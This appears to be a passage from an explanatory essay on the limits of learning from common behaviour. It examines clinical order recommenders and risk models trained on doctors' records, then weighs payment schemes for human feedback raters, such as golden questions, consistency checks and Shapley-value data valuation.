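Hospitals are a good place to test whether a system that learns people's habits learns good ones. Doctors enter their orders for tests, drugs and procedures into electronic records, which contain millions of examples of common practice. Researchers can compare that practice with research-based guidelines and patient outcomes, neither of which depends on what is common. Common practice often falls short of the guidelines. Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020), in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, cite estimates that doctors follow guidelines between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

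### How an order recommender learns

OrderRex, a prototype from Stanford, suggests orders to doctors much as an online shop shows customers what other buyers of a product also bought. It learned by counting how often items such as drugs, tests and diagnoses occurred together in the records of more than 74,000 hospital patients from 2009 to 2014. When a doctor starts entering orders for a patient, OrderRex lists the ten orders most likely to come next and, separately, ten less likely orders that are unusually common among similar patients.

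Suppose doctors order a chest X-ray for 60 percent of breathless patients and 50 percent of all patients, and a scan for blood clots for 15 percent of breathless patients and 2 percent of all patients. The X-ray would rank high on a list of the tests doctors order most often for breathless patients. The scan would rank high on a list of the tests they order disproportionately often for those patients. Neither list takes account of whether the patients got better. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex doctors who ordered this also ordered* describes the key concern as whether common practice patterns are ideal.

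ClinicNet, a later Stanford system, uses a neural network to predict which of 1,639 possible orders a doctor will place within the next day. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) compared the system's predictions with the hospital's order sets, which are checklists that committees write for situations such as admission for pneumonia. ClinicNet and the order sets each covered just under half of the orders that doctors placed. But doctors placed 32 percent of the orders that ClinicNet suggested, compared with 15 percent of those on the order sets, so a doctor would have to look through about twice as many items on order sets to find the same number of orders.

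ClinicNet could therefore save doctors effort, but the comparison doesn't show that its suggestions are better medicine. Suppose guidelines recommend a drug for every patient with some condition, but doctors order it for only 40 percent of them. Doctors also order a needless blood test for 80 percent. An order set that lists only the drug is scored as right for 40 percent of patients, and a recommender that suggests only the test is scored as right for 80 percent. The recommender scores twice as high, roughly ClinicNet's advantage over the order sets, while giving worse advice. Many items on real order sets are irrelevant to the patient, but they lower the score in the same way as good advice that doctors ignore.

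Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' decisions are "not a true gold standard", and say that having experts check so many of them would be largely infeasible. They also trained ClinicNet to predict which of the hospital's existing order sets, or checklists, a doctor would use. This way, doctors' habits determine which checklist appears, but a committee still decides what is on it.

Researchers also use common practice to judge systems that do more than predict orders. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* evaluates a system that suggests changes to order sets. Three physicians rated its suggestions on accuracy, usefulness and other criteria. The researchers also checked whether the suggestions matched past orders, and counted a proposed addition as aligned with frequent use only if its usage was above the 75th percentile. A valuable test that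 doctors rarely order would fail this check, so the physicians' ratings are better evidence of whether a suggestion is good.

### Should a recommender learn only from the best doctors?

If common practice is flawed, a hospital could try to choose whose orders the system learns from. In *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services*, Wang, Schuler and colleagues (2018) considered whether it matters if the orders come from teams with trainees or from fully qualified doctors working without them. In another 2018 study, Jason Wang, Jonathan Chen and colleagues at Stanford selected doctors by how many of their patients died.

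Chen told Stanford Medicine that he had asked several doctors how they would grade a colleague with a single number. Their answers raised difficulties such as how to allow for sicker patients and whether to count readmissions or patient satisfaction. The team chose to compare the number of deaths within 30 days with the number expected from the patients' records. "You can't really game mortality", Chen said. A doctor who knew about the ranking might improve their place in it by avoiding patients who were sicker than their records suggested. But the study used records from 2010 to 2013, so the doctors had no reason to avoid such patients for the study's sake.

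The researchers studied 1,822 clinicians at one academic hospital, placing 397 in a low-mortality group and 110 in a high-mortality group. They matched patients to make the groups comparable, then trained recommenders on each group's patients and on the patients of all clinicians. They tested the resulting order lists for six common reasons for admission, including pneumonia and chest pain.

The table gives the chance that a list ranks an order the standard supports higher than one it doesn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. The second standard is the care given to patients who did better than expected.

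| Source of the order list | Compared with guidelines | Compared with care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 86–91% | 91% |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 79–84% | 87% |
| Hospital order sets | 65–77% | 78% |

The recommender that learned from all clinicians matched the guidelines better than the one that learned only from low-mortality clinicians, and both did better than the committees' order sets. An order set is a checklist, which probably puts it at a disadvantage on a measure designed for ranked lists. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two recommenders, so their results are evidence against the worry that learning from ordinary doctors must produce worse advice than learning from a selected few.

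A large crowd can give good advice even if many members have bad habits, as long as those habits differ. If one doctor overuses a scan and another overuses an antibiotic, neither order becomes common enough to rank high. Chen explained the result similarly, saying that particular doctors' unusual behaviour had cancelled out.

The crowd also had more patients, 5,230 compared with 1,046 for the low-mortality group. Suppose doctors order a useful test for 3 percent of patients with some condition and a useless one for 1.5 percent. In a sample of 200 patients, the useless test would by chance be at least as common as the useful one about one time in five. In a sample of 1,000, that would happen less than one time in fifty. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from a wider mix of doctors and how much from having more patients. The combined effect still matters, because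 a hospital that learned only from selected doctors would usually have fewer patients to learn from too.

Selecting doctors by their patients' mortality may also do little to improve the orders. A patient's survival depends on nurses, surgeons and luck as well as on one doctor's orders. Doctors with low patient mortality may share the hospital's bad habits. If 80 percent of doctors in both groups order a needless test, neither adding doctors nor selecting them more strictly will remove it.

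The results come from one hospital and six common diagnoses, and doctors may agree less on rarer conditions. They also show only how closely the lists matched good practice, not whether doctors who used them would treat patients better.

### What happens when doctors see the suggestions?

Kumar and colleagues tested OrderRex with 43 physicians, who each treated five simulated patients with conditions such as bacterial meningitis or a blood clot in the lung. OrderRex made suggestions in three of the five cases, chosen at random for each physician. In the other two, the physician had only the usual search function and order sets. A panel of four physicians scored the orders from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

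The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with OrderRex, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.2, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The physicians also placed 9 percent more orders with OrderRex. Appropriate orders rose by an estimated 8 percent, narrowly missing statistical significance, while neutral or inappropriate ones barely changed in number. That suggests the extra orders weren't mostly bad, but the study was too small to rule out a rise of about 20 percent in neutral or inappropriate orders.

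The physicians used OrderRex's suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they were available, and 96 percent agreed that the system would be useful in their job, even though the panel found no improvement in the average order. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a system could lead doctors to follow "common, but not necessarily good" practices.

The trial gives only limited reassurance about real hospitals. The panel chose conditions for which it could identify the right treatment, and the physicians had an hour to complete the session. The panel's members, who included Chen, agreed only moderately when they first scored the orders separately, although they discussed their differences before settling on final scores.

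### When the system copies a doctor's suspicions

An order can also reflect a doctor's worry about a patient. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count live longer, on average, than patients whose count is normal but whose blood was taken at an unusual time. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night probably has a reason to be concerned, even if the result is normal.

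Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how much a model could predict from clinicians' actions alone. They used billing records for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures charged on the first day, but not the test results. The models also received basic information such as the patient's age and how they came to be admitted. The researchers compared these models with published ones that used full medical records, including test results and doctors' notes.

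The figures below give the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't.

| Outcome | Billing records | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 89% | 95% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 71% | 77% |
| Long hospital stay | 82% | 86% |

The billing models came close without using any test results. *Behind the paper machine learning for patient risk stratification*, an article about the study, gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Doctors order it when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn that patients who have the test are more likely to be having one. This prediction may be accurate, but it gives the doctor no new information.

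The comparison doesn't prove that models with full records also rely on doctors' suspicions. A very sick patient has both worrying test results and a long list of treatments, so two models could make similar predictions from different evidence. The billing models also had far more admissions to learn from than the published ones, which covered only two hospitals and used a full 24 hours of data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore treat the billing models as a benchmark that other models should beat before anyone claims they can guide decisions about individual patients. They think models that learn from clinicians' actions could still help hospitals plan staffing.

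A model that relies on a doctor's suspicion can also be wrong after the doctor has changed their mind. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, sees a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises the same concern about the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 20 minutes, the model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It is part of record-keeping software that serves 54 percent of patients in the United States, according to the company's chief executive. A fairer test uses only the predictions made before doctors begin treating a patient for sepsis. A model that scores well mainly after treatment starts doesn't give hospitals the early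 warning they want.

This also makes it harder to use patient outcomes to correct an order recommender. Patients who have a troponin test are probably more likely to die than those who don't, because doctors order it for people with worrying symptoms. A system that favoured orders associated with survival might advise against testing for heart attacks. To avoid this, researchers have to compare similar patients who received different care, but the records may not contain what worried the doctor.

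### What if doctors already order too many tests?

*Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering* (Li, Scowen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows clinicians how often others order the 11 most common laboratory tests. It uses data from 8 million visits to 35 Australian facilities. For a patient with a given problem, urgency, age and sex, it shows the chance that a clinician at a particular hospital would order each test, alongside the state average. The researchers demonstrated a prototype to staff at a large emergency department in 2023.

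Triage nurses and junior doctors thought the tool could remind them of tests they might forget. Senior clinicians questioned whether common behaviour was the right standard, and preferred advice based on evidence or official guidelines. Senior doctors feared that juniors who saw a 65 percent chance of a test being ordered might order it when they otherwise wouldn't. They also pointed out that the state average could be misleading, since the one hospital that differs from the rest might be the one doing it right.

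One clinician guessed that the proper rate for ordering common blood tests was closer to 40 percent than 60 percent. If the tool displayed 60 percent, and that persuaded a tenth of the doctors who would not have ordered a test to order one, the rate would rise to 64 percent, further from what the clinician considered right.

The same information could also reduce overuse. A senior doctor said the department tested everyone's urine, ordering far more of these tests than average, and thought the tool could help show staff that they should stop. An intern said they would be less likely to order a test if their rate was much higher than the state's. Comparisons with common practice are therefore more useful for correcting a department's unusual bad habits than for correcting those that every department shares.

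The fear of over-ordering remains a prediction, because Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the tool changed anyone's orders. They interviewed 15 clinicians at one hospital and held a forum that included the directors of two other emergency departments. They also cite a simulated experiment by Leis and colleagues in which standard admission order sets led doctors to order more unnecessary tests. Those order sets were meant to improve compliance with guidelines, so listing a test may itself encourage doctors to order it, whether the list comes from a committee or an algorithm.

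Some senior clinicians also suggested reporting the ordering patterns of individual doctors, to help plan training. If a hospital began to judge doctors by how closely their orders matched the average, a doctor who stopped ordering a needless but popular test would look worse than colleagues who kept ordering it.

### Would a system that keeps learning do as well?

The Stanford recommenders learned from orders that doctors had placed without seeing the recommenders' suggestions. Once a hospital uses such a system, its records will include orders that the system prompted. If the system keeps learning from them, a suggestion can become more common just because the system listed it, as in the earlier example of the programming assistant. The crowd's advantage could also shrink, because doctors who follow the same suggestions no longer make independent mistakes.

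None of these studies measured that effect. OrderRex's algorithm can keep learning from new records, but Kumar and colleagues stopped its training at 2014 to keep it the same throughout the trial. The 9 percent rise in orders therefore shows how physicians reacted to a fixed system during a single session. The increase could grow if the system learned from the extra orders, or fade as doctors got used to ignoring poor suggestions.

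Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem with risk predictions. A doctor who sees an unexpected warning may order more tests to find the reason, so the new records differ from the model's training data. If the model treats the extra tests as signs of a doctor's suspicion, it could raise its estimate again. The researchers raise this change in doctors' behaviour as a risk but did not test for it.

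Freezing a system avoids this feedback but lets it go out of date. Suppose a better drug appears in the last year of a system's six years of training data, and doctors give it to a fifth of eligible patients that year. It would appear in only about 3 percent of the relevant records, so the system would rarely suggest it, even if doctors adopted it quickly afterwards.

A hospital could measure the effect by turning off the suggestions for randomly chosen patients and comparing both groups' orders with guidelines over time. Doctors might carry habits from one group to the other, so assigning whole hospitals at random would be a cleaner test. A hospital could also train later versions of the system only on orders that doctors placed without suggestions.

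Measuring the effect on deaths would take far more patients. About 1.7 percent of the 42.9 million admissions ended in death. A hospital would need about 84,000 patients in each group to detect a one-tenth reduction in that rate by the usual statistical standards. Checking against guidelines would give an answer sooner, but only for conditions that have good guidelines.

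## Can people be paid for feedback that improves the model?

A hospital can check doctors' orders against guidelines and patients' health, but employers of raters rarely have a comparable standard for a single rating. Many instead judge raters by how fast they work, how often their work is accepted, or how often they agree with other raters. Employers can tie pay more closely to usefulness by testing raters on questions with known answers, checking how carefully they work, or measuring how their feedback affects the model.

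### Bonuses for golden questions

Employers mostly use golden questions to catch bad raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also studied them as a basis for pay. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to do nine tasks each, two of which were golden questions. In most tasks, participants read two answers to a risky request, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer one. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half the base payment.

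For 45 of the participants, the two golden questions looked like the other seven tasks. Those who answered both correctly got 92.2 percent of those seven tasks right, compared with 81.1 percent for those who missed at least one. The other 45 participants saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to choose, and their figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that disguised golden questions are better at identifying good raters, but with so few people and tasks, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

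Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It also doesn't show whether people who pass do well on hard questions, because the other seven tasks had fairly clear answers.

A bonus of this size gives raters little reason to take care. Suppose the base payment is $1 and the bonus for getting both golden questions right is 50 cents. A careful rater who is right 90 percent of the time earns the bonus 81 percent of the time, and a rater who guesses earns it 25 percent of the time. The careful rater therefore makes $1.41 on average and the guesser $1.13, a difference of 28 cents, or about 3 cents per task. Being careful pays better per minute only if it takes less than 25 percent longer than guessing. If it takes twice as long, the bonus has to exceed $3.20, and a careful rater will miss it almost one time in five.

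Many careless raters glance at the answers instead of guessing. If glancing gets 85 percent of the golden questions right, working carefully raises a rater's expected earnings from the 50-cent bonus by only about 4 cents in total across all nine tasks.

Using more golden questions reduces the role of luck, and Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. But raters who know the pass mark can aim for it. If the pass mark is 80 right answers out of 100, a rater with 90 percent accuracy almost always passes, and one who eases off to 86 percent still passes about 96 percent of the time. The more golden questions there are, the closer to the pass mark a rater can safely work. An employer who wants 90 percent accuracy therefore has to set the pass mark close to 90, and some raters who are that accurate will fail.

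Raters who can recognise golden questions can answer those carefully and guess the rest. With two golden questions, such a rater passes 81 percent of the time, as often as one who answers everything carefully, but the other seven ratings are useless. Raters may recognise a golden question because its answer is unusually obvious or because they have seen it before. If 1,000 raters each answer 50 golden questions from a pool of 200, each question appears 250 times, so raters have many chances to tell each other which questions are golden.

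Liu and colleagues suggest producing new golden questions cheaply by having a reward model select the pairs of answers it is most confident about. For most of the six public datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. But a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will tend to select pairs in which the longer answer wins, and raters who judge by length will pass. An employer who suspects this shortcut can add golden questions whose better answer is the shorter one, but this works only for shortcuts the employer has thought of. Golden questions also can't test judgement on matters where careful people disagree.

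### Expert checks and repeated questions

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by four of the same five researchers, addresses such disagreements. In its model, a rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The employer can't observe that share directly, but it can ask an expert to label some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater agrees. It can also show the rater some comparisons twice and count how often the rater makes the same choice.

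Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer answer A to answer B, and the expert also has a 70 percent chance of choosing A. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, and a rater who chooses at random agrees 50 percent of the time. If careful raters make the same choice 95 percent of the time when a question is repeated, they differ from random raters by 45 percentage points on repeated questions, compared with 8 points on agreement with the expert.

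If every comparison is a close call, the employer would need about 15,000 expert checks per rater, or about 165 repeated questions, to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who tosses a coin for a fifth of the comparisons, by the usual statistical standards. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of four public datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater to make mistakes reasonably rare. They point out that an employer who could afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the rating.

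Better monitoring also makes pay depend less on luck. Suppose that judging a whole batch carefully costs a rater $20 worth of effort. If pay depends on agreement with an expert, each of the 8 percentage points of agreement gained by being careful has to be worth $2.50 to cover that. With 100 checks, luck typically moves a careful rater's agreement rate by about 5 points, which changes their pay by about $12. With repeated questions, each point has to be worth only 44 cents, and luck typically changes the rater's pay by about $1. Most people dislike unpredictable wages, so an employer who uses the riskier scheme has to pay more on average.

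Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts, a single bonus for reaching a pass mark and pay that rises with every match. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could see the rater's effort. In their model, raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 removes about three-quarters of that loss when pay rises with every match, but only a little over half with a single bonus. They also prove that, as the number of checks grows, no other type of contract reduces the loss faster. These results come from proofs and simulations, not experiments with paid raters.

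The model's weakness is that careless raters don't have to choose at random. One who always picks the longer answer repeats every choice and scores 100 percent, while the careful rater scores 95. A rater can also score 100 percent by remembering their earlier choices or copying a chatbot that always gives the same verdict. Changing the order of the two answers catches raters who always click the first one, but not raters who use these other methods.

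Paying for consistency could also penalise honest people who have no stable opinion. The person who gave the same reply to "Hello" three different scores might start rating every greeting 50 to earn a bonus, without having formed an opinion about greetings. Repeated questions are therefore most useful for catching random answers, and an employer needs other checks to catch raters who follow a fixed rule.

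### Paying for the effect on the model

An employer could pay raters for how much their feedback improves the model instead of checking their work. A contribution's influence is how much worse the model performs on a test set when trained without it. In *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) propose paying contributors in proportion to their influence. They study linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a wine's quality score, from a weighted sum of other measurements. They prove that, under some assumptions, contributors can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly if everyone else does.

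Their analysis also covers a mixture of honest and made-up data. If a share p of n contributions is honest, each honest contribution has an influence of about 2r(1 − p)²/n and each made-up one has about −2rp(1 − p)/n, where r measures how far apart a model trained on honest data and one trained on made-up data would be. When 80 percent of the data is honest, a made-up contribution does four times as much harm as an honest one does good. People who make up data therefore lose money by taking part, if the employer has an independent test set of honest data.

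Without an independent test set, the employer has to build one from the contributions. If honest and made-up data are equally noisy, honest people then earn more only if they supply more than half the data. If the made-up data is less noisy, they have to supply a larger share. If this carries over to ratings, honest raters would be at a disadvantage against people who choose by length, because those people always agree with each other and so their ratings have very little noise.

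Payment by influence also falls quickly as data accumulates. In one of the formulas, an employer who starts with 100 random data points pays an eighth of the initial rate after 100 contributions, and 1/125 of it after 400. Richardson and colleagues see this as an advantage because it encourages people to contribute early, but a rater who joins later may do equally careful work for almost nothing. Richardson and colleagues tested the method in simulations with data on subjects such as wine and air quality, not with paid contributors.

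Influence can also undervalue people whose work overlaps. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate answers to medical questions, and Carla rates answers to legal ones. On a test of 50 medical and 50 legal questions, training on Ana's ratings, Ben's or both adds 12 correct medical answers, and training on Carla's adds 6 correct legal ones. Removing only Ana's ratings doesn't change the score because Ben's are still there, and removing only Ben's doesn't either. Ana and Ben therefore each have an influence of zero, although together they supplied 12 of the 18 additional correct answers.

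*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every order in which the group could have formed. Three people can join in six orders. Ana adds 12 correct answers in the three orders where she joins before Ben and none in the other three, so her value is 36/6 = 6. Ben's value is also 6, by the same calculation. Carla adds 6 in every order, so her value is 6 too. The three values sum to 18, the whole improvement.

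The values depend on the test set. The last column below shows what happens if all 100 questions are medical and the model improves at the same rate.

| Contributor | Influence, mixed test | Shapley value, mixed test | Shapley value, medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Ghorbani and Zou prove that, up to a constant multiplier, only this method meets three fairness conditions. Contributors who never change the result get nothing, two who always add the same amount get equal values, and values from separate tests add up. The second condition makes copying profitable. If Ben copied Ana's ratings, he would earn as much as she did. If he submitted the copies from two accounts, the three accounts would split the credit for the 12 correct answers equally, giving him 8 and Ana 4.

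### Who chooses the test set?

Paying raters for how much their feedback improves the model gives them a reason to tailor that feedback to the test set used to measure the improvement. Raters who learn that the test set contains only medical questions have no financial reason to rate legal answers carefully. If the people who labelled the test set preferred long answers, raters could also earn more by choosing them.

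An unsuitable test set can make honest data look harmful. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the value of data from 22 British health centres for predicting who would develop various cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham data had a clearly negative value. Older people were generally more likely to develop the disease, but in the Nottingham data, patients with and without it did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this explains the negative value. A rater whose community differs from the people represented in the test set could similarly lose money for honestly reporting that community's views.

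Even random changes to the test set can alter payments. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added noise to the test examples of simple models that classify each item by its nearest neighbours. The Shapley values of the training data shrank towards zero, and fewer of them were positive, although the training data hadn't changed. Their correction brought the values close to the originals, but it uses results from the noise-free test set, so an employer with only a noisy one couldn't apply it. Shen and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the test procedure in a data market, and an employer who wanted to pay less would have a reason to do so.

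Calculating exact values for many people is also impractical because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. Three contributors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 form about a million. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) offers faster approximations. Ghorbani and Zou add data in randomly sampled orders and stop once more of it barely changes the result, but this still requires training the model many times. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes these values as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, but Liu, Cai and colleagues consider it infeasible to judge individual raters by a finished language model, because developers mix ratings with data from many other sources.

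One rater's effect on the model may also be too small to measure. If 10,000 raters improve a model's score by 5 percentage points on a test of 10,000 questions, the model answers 500 more questions correctly, or a twentieth of a question per rater. Random variation between training runs would probably be much larger. An employer could instead measure the effect of groups of raters, but each rater would then have less reason to be careful.

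The same measurements may work better for finding suspicious ratings than for setting pay. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers took human comparisons of chatbot answers and flipped some labels to imitate raters who favour long or sycophantic answers. They then estimated each label's influence using a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, which identified the biased labels better than the other methods they tested. The bias was artificial, so real shortcuts may be harder to find. The employer also needs trustworthy test labels, but only for an audit, and raters have less reason to game influence if it doesn't affect their pay.

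### Flat pay, training and longer contracts

Employers can also leave the score as it is and weaken the incentive to game it. If the fast and careful raters in the first example both earn $20 an hour, however many comparisons they finish, rushing no longer earns more. Each careful comparison then costs the employer $3.33 instead of 50 cents, so this makes sense only if the employer prefers a few sound judgements to many quick ones. Hourly pay also doesn't stop raters from working slowly and carelessly, and a daily quota would bring back the pressure to rush.

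Raters on longer contracts have more to lose by cheating. Suppose a rater earns $100 a week more than they could elsewhere, and the employer has a 5 percent chance each week of catching and dismissing them if they cheat. If the rater expects another 26 weeks of work, a week of cheating puts $2,600 at risk, for an expected loss of $130. With only two weeks left, the expected loss is $10. A longer contract also gives the employer time to collect evidence. If a rater judges six comparisons an hour and one in ten is a repeat, the 165 repeats in the earlier example take 275 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work.

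The threat of dismissal can backfire if raters don't trust the checks. Carol, for example, used a chatbot because she was afraid of failing review. Employers who rely on this threat need clear rules and a way for raters to challenge mistakes.

Training helps people who want to do well but don't know how. Most of the American data workers surveyed said they regularly lacked training. In a small experiment by Sharma and colleagues, practical help also improved users' feedback.

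But people can also learn to please the checkers, as the CommonsenseQA 2.0 players may have done when their questions became easier. Neither experiment compared training to a bonus or hourly pay, so they don't show which would improve feedback most for the same money.

### Feedback from people who aren't paid

These pay schemes don't apply to people who give implicit feedback, because nobody pays them for it. Checking their consistency wouldn't help either, because a programmer who always accepts the familiar method is consistent, and that habit is what the developer needs to correct for. A developer can correct for users who like an answer without reacting to it, but the data will still reflect what users like rather than what works best.

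A developer can use influence and Shapley values to decide how much weight to give each piece of data, without paying anyone. Ghorbani and Zou adapt models to new data by removing training data with negative value, then giving more weight to the data that most improves results on the new task. A developer of a programming assistant could do something similar, using a test set that records whether code worked. If the test set only recorded which suggestions users accepted, the method would give more weight to data that reflects their existing habits.

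Reweighting can't supply evidence that the developer never collected, though, so the assistant still has to offer users both methods.
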